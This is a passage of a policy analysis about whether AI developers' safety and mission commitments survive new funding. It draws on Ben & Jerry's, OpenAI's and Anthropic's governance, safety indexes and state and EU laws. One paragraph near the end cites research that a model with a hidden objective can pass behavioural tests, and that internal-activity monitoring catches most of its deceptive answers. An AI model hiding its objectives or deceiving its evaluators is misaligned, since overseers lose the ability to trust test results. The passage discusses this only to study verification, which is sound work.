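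An organisation's quality ratings can also rise without its service improving. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 US home health agencies that changed owner between 2016 and 2019. Only 60 went from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit. Three years after the sale, the agencies' official quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. The improvement came partly from measures that the agencies reported themselves, such as patients' progress in bathing. Hospital admissions and emergency visits, which researchers could check in insurance claims, did not change, so the agencies may simply have learned to record better scores.

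This finding applies quite directly to AI, because developers also mostly report their own safety scores. Those scores are more like an agency's reports about bathing than a count of deaths. If they improve after a change of funding, outsiders should look for evidence from sources other than the developer. Picone and colleagues' idea that owners cut what buyers can't see also fits AI, because most of the people protected by a safety commitment never see the developer's internal testing.

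The size of the effects found in hospitals does not show how large the effects would be at AI developers, where they could be larger or smaller. Hospitals work under detailed regulation, and a public insurer records what happens to their patients. AI developers face far fewer rules, and the worst harms that their commitments address may be very rare or may not have happened yet. If dropping a safeguard doubled a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year, its chance of going five years without one would fall only from about 95% to 90%, so its record would probably look the same either way. Even if researchers could follow 237 such developers for two years, they would expect about five catastrophes at the lower rate and nine or ten at the higher. A clean record after a change of funding is therefore much weaker evidence of safety at an AI company than at a hospital.

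### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Hospital studies cover services, not who can overrule investors. On that question, the closest precedent for OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support causes such as sustainable farming. Its share price fell by about half during the 1990s, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $43.60 a share. A group of investors that Cohen helped lead had proposed $38, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025).

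Unilever accepted unusual conditions when it bought Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept a board of 11, with two members chosen by Unilever and nine independent directors who picked their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The agreement did not specify what would happen if a decision fell within both the board's and Unilever's responsibilities.

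Unilever and the board settled their disputes privately for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont, and the board objected that this would devastate the local economy. The board says Unilever then dropped the plan. If so, the mission had been tested, because Unilever kept open a factory it would otherwise have closed.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board objected to sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including the West Bank. Israeli law apparently prevented Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that promise.

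Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it had also published disappointing results, so the boycott does not account for the whole fall. State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of its securities, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so these sales equalled less than 1% of its value.

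Unilever overrode the board in June 2022. To settle Zinger's lawsuit, it gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the disputed territories. The board sued, but a judge declined to intervene while the case continued because the alleged harm was too speculative. The two sides settled that December, and Unilever agreed, among other things, to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and suppressed its public statements.

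By the end of 2025, Unilever had spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the parent company had chosen. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

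### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and nobody can measure a benefit to society well enough to reward them for it. Guardians can therefore make a decision that costs investors a great deal and also harms their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

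Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors wanted to stop Zinger's sales but ended up making them permanent. They also think the board went beyond its mission, which they describe as limited to matters such as sustainability and philanthropy. That reading is open to dispute, because the mission statement quoted by van den Hoek also commits the company to supporting "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

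Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, which ended with Altman back in charge and most of the directors gone. Two senior figures with a reputation for caution, Sutskever and Murati, later left and founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors put investors at risk and may have made OpenAI less safe. This case is less clear than Ben & Jerry's, because the directors complained mainly about Altman's honesty and OpenAI's investors ended up with shares worth far more than before. Sutskever and Murati might also have left if the board had done nothing.

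Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the risk in place, because directors must still ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions. They don't expect another crisis soon, however, and give several reasons:

- The new directors probably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones.
- Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less.
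- Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company.
- The nonprofit owns shares, so it would lose money if the company gave up profits.

Each of these reasons for investors to relax is also a reason to doubt that the directors would stop a dangerous project. Fried and Reiter expect the risk to investors to grow over time, as new directors face unforeseen disputes. Ben & Jerry's had quiet directors in 2000, but their successors came into conflict with the company's owner.

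### The kill switch

Anthropic limited this risk by giving shareholders the power to override its trust. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, since trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that most investors would find unreasonable. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

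This assumes that investors would recognise the danger. Trustees are most useful when they see a risk that investors have missed, or one that would be expensive for investors to admit. The switch would then discourage a wise intervention as much as a foolish one.

Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, that they expected further share sales to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for the founders to stop other investors from using the switch. The listing instead secured the founders' control of the general vote, so the switch may now give investors less protection from the trustees than Fried and Reiter thought. Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Sutskever and Murati did not install guardians at their own companies.

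### Control and contractual promises

Ben & Jerry's directors lost the dispute over Israel and later lost their seats, although Fried and Reiter describe them as fully insulated from investors. Van den Hoek, then a law student at New York University, used the same history to examine which of the company's protections had lasted. The table gives the resulting ranking, which also draws on the cases of OpenAI and Craigslist, an advertising website.

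| Safeguard | Example | Protection for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners, with limits on selling shares | Craigslist | Highest |
| A trusted group that chooses its own successors | Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Moderate |
| A cap on investors' returns | OpenAI | Limited |
| A mission statement in the founding documents | Ben & Jerry's | Limited |
| A veto over certain decisions | Ben & Jerry's board | Limited |
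| The buyer's contractual promises | Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's | Lowest |

Promises ranked last because they were hard to enforce once the buyer owned the company. After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, its contract with the company was in effect a contract with itself, and the former shareholders could no longer enforce it. Google's promises to DeepMind had the same weakness. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, by contrast, kept choosing like-minded successors and were still suing Unilever more than twenty years after the sale.

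Even the highest-ranked safeguard is imperfect. One of Craigslist's few owners sold a minority stake to eBay, which wanted the site to make more money. A Delaware court later struck down two of the three defensive measures the other owners had taken against eBay.

Van den Hoek also expected the control held by Ben & Jerry's independent directors to survive the spin-off, but Magnum pushed them out within a year. The ranking still has some support, since the directors kept their seats for three years after Unilever had overridden them on Israel. But their right to choose their successors depended on rules that their new owner rewrote. OpenAI's nonprofit is better placed because it must notify California before it agrees to a material cut in its control rights. No public official oversaw the Ben & Jerry's directors' rights, and they had to go to court themselves.

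### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Two large companies with both outside investors and a controlling charity or foundation have avoided this kind of conflict. A trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker, and appoints all the company's directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds medical research and other causes, appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

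Both owners need their company to make money. If Hershey's profits fall, the trust has less to spend on the school, so its trustees want much the same thing as other shareholders. Fried and Reiter conclude that these examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors much, because the company's nonprofit may have to turn down a profitable project to protect the public.

Control by a charity is easier to preserve when it seldom costs investors anything, so these mission-controlled companies are weak evidence that a safety promise to halt a valuable product would last. OpenAI's nonprofit partly resembles Hershey's trust, because it too relies on its shares to pay for its charitable work.

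## What predicted whether a commitment survived

The table lists 15 commitments from the preceding cases, grades what happened to each after a change of funding, and records whether the organisation had ever lost anything by honouring it.

| Commitment | Change of funding | Grade | Tested? | Who could enforce or amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: fixed cap on investors' returns | Microsoft's 2023 investment, then the 2025 recapitalization | Dropped | No | Nonprofit's board, by agreement with investors |
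| OpenAI: mission first in every decision | 2025 recapitalization | Weakened | No; the board reversed itself in 2023 | Nonprofit's board; two attorneys general |
| OpenAI: safety committee's power over releases | 2025 recapitalization | Kept | Yes, through two delays | Nonprofit's board; California's attorney general |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing for Superalignment | Growing reliance on sales and investment | Dropped | No | OpenAI's managers |
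| OpenAI: publishing most of its research | Investment from 2019 | Weakened | No | OpenAI's managers |
| DeepMind: ethics board | 2014 sale to Google | Replaced | No | Google |
| DeepMind: no military use | 2014 sale to Google | Dropped | Not known | Google; possibly the founders |
| Google: no weapons | None, but a prospect of government sales | Dropped | Yes, in 2018 | Google's managers |
| Anthropic: trust elects most directors | 2026 listing | Kept | No | Trustees; large majorities of shareholders |
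| Anthropic: promise to pause | Funding rounds up to February 2026 | Dropped | No | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Pentagon contract | Kept | Yes, in 2026 | Anthropic's managers |
| xAI: benefit-corporation status | 2024 funding round | Dropped | No | Shareholders |
| xAI: published numerical limits | SpaceX's 2026 listing | Weakened | No | xAI's managers; in part, California's attorney general |
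| EleutherAI: open release | Corporate donations from 2023 | Kept | No | Its own leaders |
| METR: no payment from developers | Larger donations | Kept | Yes, by refusing gifts | Its own leaders |

The organisations kept three of the four tested commitments, meaning those they had given something up to honour, but only two of the other 11. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because a promise that a company abandons the first time it requires a sacrifice never counts as tested. A past sacrifice also does not guarantee that a commitment will last. Google gave up a chance at a large Pentagon contract in 2018 and dropped its exclusion of weapons seven years later.

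These cases are well documented but are not a random sample, and several explanations fit most of them. Comparing cases that differ in one main respect is therefore more informative than counting cases.

### Enforcement, wording and amendment

Comparing OpenAI and xAI helps show whether an outside enforcer matters. Both had a legal duty to benefit the public, and both wanted to loosen it as they raised money. While OpenAI's plans were still changing, Lawfare pointed out that the outcome depended on how two attorneys general interpreted its founding documents. Those officials got the nonprofit's control restored to the plan. No official had a say at xAI, which dropped its duty without public notice.

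Anthropic's two exclusions are the best counterexample. The company kept them even though no outsider could force it to, and the most powerful outsider involved punished it for doing so.

A commitment also needs an enforcer who wants what it protects. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls this arrangement "curious". Shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it follow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

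Precise wording helps outsiders notice a broken promise, but it does less to make the promise last. Anthropic's exclusions were narrow enough that both sides knew what they were disputing, so the company could keep them while giving up its other restrictions. But Google dropped its commitment on weapons, which was worded just as plainly, and xAI withdrew the exact percentages it had published.

An organisation can drop a vague promise without having to admit it. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's safeguards before and after its proposed restructuring and marked several as "unknown". One was the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to AGI. OpenAI left that promise out of its principles a year later.

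A precise trigger can also backfire. Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund explain this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, where they set out the company's reasons for changing the policy. A threshold is more reliable if someone other than the developer decides whether a model has crossed it.

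How hard a commitment was to change mattered in some cases, but a consent requirement protects a commitment only if someone whose consent is needed wants to keep it. OpenAI cannot change the mission in its company's founding document without the nonprofit's written consent, whereas Google ended its exclusion of weapons by rewriting a web page. OpenAI's profit cap was written into signed contracts, which are also harder to change than a web page, but the cap ended because investors wanted it gone and the nonprofit's board agreed.

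### Cost and commercial value

The burden a commitment placed on the new funder did not reliably predict whether it survived. EleutherAI's open release fits the expectation that less burdensome commitments are easier to keep, because several of its corporate donors stood to gain from open models. But DeepMind's ethics board reportedly met only once, although it would have required little more of Google than some meetings. Even an easy commitment can lapse because nobody in charge cares enough to maintain it. Anthropic's exclusions survived even though the Pentagon considered them unacceptable.

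Some commitments have commercial value, as when OpenAI protected its own customers by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But commercial value does not explain why Anthropic risked billions of dollars in sales over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its refusal may have earned some goodwill, but the company could hardly have counted on enough to cover such a loss.

### Staff leverage and "amoral drift"

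Google's staff pushed the company into its 2018 weapons pledge, and OpenAI's staff helped defeat the nonprofit's board in 2023. Staff leverage was decisive both times, so leverage alone cannot predict whether a commitment survives. The outcome also depends on what the staff want and what they stand to lose.

The Harvard Law Review chapter offers an explanation based on amoral drift, the tendency of publicly traded companies to shed their social commitments even if most shareholders would like to keep them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in 2017.

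Suppose a responsible company's shares are worth $100. A bidder offers $110, because it could make more money by polluting. Each shareholder would give up $15 to prevent the pollution, so together they would rather refuse the bid. But a small shareholder's decision almost never determines the outcome, so each one can take the extra $10 without feeling responsible for the pollution, and the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this may start polluting first to keep the share price up and bidders away. Hart and Zingales think a company can drift towards polluting even without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

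The usual remedies move power from shareholders to a protected board or a controlling owner, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders were a smaller threat than "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in the company's future profits. Engineers and a cloud supplier can bring the company to a halt by leaving, while ordinary investors can only complain or sell.

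Shares also change how much risk employees will accept. Suppose a plan has an even chance of tripling a company's value or closing it. An employee who receives only a salary gains nothing if the plan succeeds and loses a job if it fails. A colleague with $2 million in shares would end up with either $6 million or nothing, an average of $3 million, and may find the gamble attractive. At OpenAI, the valuation at which employees could sell their shares rose from $29 billion to roughly $80 billion in about a year.

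The chapter suggests two ways to reduce the problem:

- **Pay linked to safety.** Employees would receive more shares after, typically, three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Someone independent would have to measure the results, and three years is too short for dangers that might take decades to appear.
- **Debt linked to the mission.** A company could borrow money that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash. The difficulty is finding enough lenders willing to accept poor returns.

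The theory fits OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 well, although the chapter describes its account of the board's thinking as speculation. The theory also predicted that Anthropic would drift towards profit, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic's staff held valuable shares when the company defied the Pentagon, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court.

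The amount at stake may explain some of the difference. Project Maven was a small contract for Google, so opposing it put little of the staff's wealth at risk. OpenAI's employees had much of their wealth tied to the company, whose survival was in doubt. If so, owning shares makes staff less likely to defend a commitment when doing so endangers the whole company, but may have little effect on smaller disputes.

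### Leaders' conviction

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" explains why OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. OpenAI had the most elaborate structure for protecting its mission of any leading developer, yet it "did not visibly resist". Anthropic had a less elaborate structure, but its leader was willing to accept an enormous commercial risk.

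Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's safeguards respond to the wrong events. They work best at formal checkpoints, such as a decision to release a model, but steady commercial pressure may never trigger a checkpoint, and a government can apply more force than any company can withstand. Delaware law also lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which Goldblatt thinks shields the decisions that most need scrutiny at a company with a mission. He still sees value in structure because it makes failures more visible and more expensive, which gives regulators something to act on.

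In the Pentagon dispute, all four suppliers faced the same demand, so differences in the demand cannot explain why only Anthropic refused. Anthropic's legal form did not require it to refuse, and directors of an ordinary Delaware company could probably have justified refusing as good for the company's long-term value.

But conviction can only partly explain the outcome, because Anthropic also dropped a commitment that week. On 24 February it published the policy that removed its promise to pause. Two days later Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon, keeping another commitment at great risk. Anthropic had the same leaders, investors and legal form when it made both decisions. Conviction may still have been necessary for the refusal.

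Conviction is also hard to measure separately from its results. If the only evidence that Amodei had more conviction than Sam Altman is that Amodei refused, then conviction doesn't explain the refusal. Better evidence would come from before the dispute, or from how a leader behaves over many decisions. Convictions can also change. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a ban on military use when they sold the company, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, later co-wrote the post defending Google's decision to drop its exclusion of weapons.

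### Pressure from rivals

The promise to pause depended more on competitors than the two exclusions did. A pause by one developer does not stop the others, but refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance keeps Claude out of that work even if a rival takes it on.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Google and Meta had not changed owners or their main source of funding, so a change of funder cannot fully explain the pattern. Competition could have affected all four companies.

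According to Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, Anthropic used to plan strict future safeguards, with an escape clause for lowering them, and now plans less strict ones that it may strengthen. It did not lower the safeguards already in place, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protections if the cost was comparable.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its escape clause, or admitted that it would probably not pause. They preferred the third option because it was honest. That is a reasonable defence of the announcement but a weaker one of the policy because, as they acknowledge, a pause could have warned governments that the danger was serious in a way that a report would not.

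They also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When one company relaxes a rule, it can give its competitors a reason to do the same. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-funded developers in several countries stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

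Competitive pressure does not always override safety commitments. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though three rivals accepted them. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that it could safely continue.

### Government institutes with the same funder

Two government bodies changed direction even though taxpayers still funded them. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and later that year the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, group these changes with a shift in the emphasis of international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. They found a separate cause for each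 shift, but all the shifts moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

These cases make it harder to blame investors for every similar change at a company. Governments have no shareholders, yet they also moved away from the language of safety while developers were weakening their policies. However, a government's priorities can change while its source of money stays the same. A new US administration controlled the budget by the time CAISI replaced the earlier institute, much as a company can get a new chief executive while keeping the same legal owner.

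A change of name is also weak evidence about an organisation's daily work. The British institute's stated purpose narrowed, but Seth and Sankarapu report that it and several independent evaluators had expanded their voluntary pre-release access to developers' models.

Research findings can change safety work too. Google DeepMind's researchers moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer the internal workings of AI models, partly because simpler tools had performed better on practical tasks. This change came long after Google bought DeepMind, and the researchers' results explain it more directly than the company's ownership does.

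### Two indexes of company behaviour

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with a maximum of 4.3, and averaged them.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
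|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

A company's source of funding did not reliably predict whether its safety commitments survived. Anthropic and xAI both raised venture capital and both began as companies with a legal public purpose, but their records on safety commitments differ widely. Google DeepMind and Meta both rely on large listed technology businesses, but DeepMind's record is considerably better than Meta's.

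The three leaders received much higher grades for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. This matches Anthropic's changes, which dropped its promise to pause and added reports. The gap in grades could also simply mean that writing reports is easier than solving an open technical problem.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, a period in which SpaceX bought it. It also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. The timing suggests that the change of ownership may have mattered, but most of xAI's co-founders left in the same months. Meta rose from sixth to fourth with no comparable change in its funding.

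The index has several weaknesses as a check on the role of money. Only five of the nine companies completed the survey, and the experts relied largely on what companies disclosed. They also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. The governance grade measures who controls a company less than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblower protections. The evidence ended before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and before Anthropic listed its shares.

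A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

That fall exaggerates how much individual companies changed. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies also became less cooperative. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

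The changes at individual companies don't follow their funding closely:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Funding during that period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | Several billion dollars of new investment |
| Google | −6 | No new main funder |
| OpenAI | −14 | New investment and a restructuring |
| Meta | −29 | No new main funder |

Meta's score halved without a new funder, while Anthropic's fell only slightly as it raised large sums. OpenAI's score fell more than Anthropic's, which is consistent with commercial pressure, but Meta's fell twice as much as OpenAI's.

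Who a company sells to seems to be a better guide. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, had the three highest scores, with IBM at 95. This supports the argument that customers can make some commitments worth keeping, since a business that builds products on a model needs to know about it. But many points are for disclosures about training data, energy and labour, so a company can score well without strong protections against catastrophe. Wan and colleagues also note that scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put into preparing their reports.

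### Rules that apply whoever pays

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised the concern, based on the first index, that voluntary safety promises were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Some legal duties now exist, but they cover only part of what companies had promised.

| Rule | Status | What it fixes | Who can act on a breach |
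|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Legal duty | Published safety framework and incident reports | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legal duty | Written safety policy and incident reports | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Legal duty | Assessing and reducing the most serious risks, security and incident reports | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act | More detailed safety and reporting methods | European Commission, under the Act itself |
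| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls and board review | Nobody |

The three laws, in California, New York and the EU, grew partly out of the safety frameworks that Anthropic and then 11 other companies adopted, according to Williams and Freund. A large developer covered by the laws can no longer drop its safety policy entirely in response to a new investor. However, none of the laws includes the promise to pause that was in Anthropic's first policy.

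SB 53 also lets each developer write most of its own standards. xAI removed its numerical limits while the law was in force. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring an outside party to assess safety and developers to have a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophic risk but removed the means of verifying companies' claims. They also list civil penalties as removed, although SB 53 does include some.

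Stricter wording would solve only part of the problem. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model with a hidden objective can behave exactly like a safe one during a test, so good test results cannot rule out a hidden objective. In one experiment they cite, researchers who could examine a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely get that access, and current laws don't guarantee it. A developer can therefore obey every reporting rule and still be wrong about whether its model is safe.

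Governments have stronger powers under other laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security under export-control rules. An official could stop a model regardless of what investors or trustees wanted. But the government uses that power for what it regards as national security, which may conflict with a company's safety commitments, as it did in the Pentagon dispute.

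The White House accord is broader than SB 53 in some respects but has no legal force. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

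Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that evaluators face when developers pay them. The accord is still an unusually good way to study the influence of money, because six companies with different owners and sources of income have made the same promises with the same deadlines. Outsiders will be able to see which companies keep their promises when doing so becomes inconvenient.
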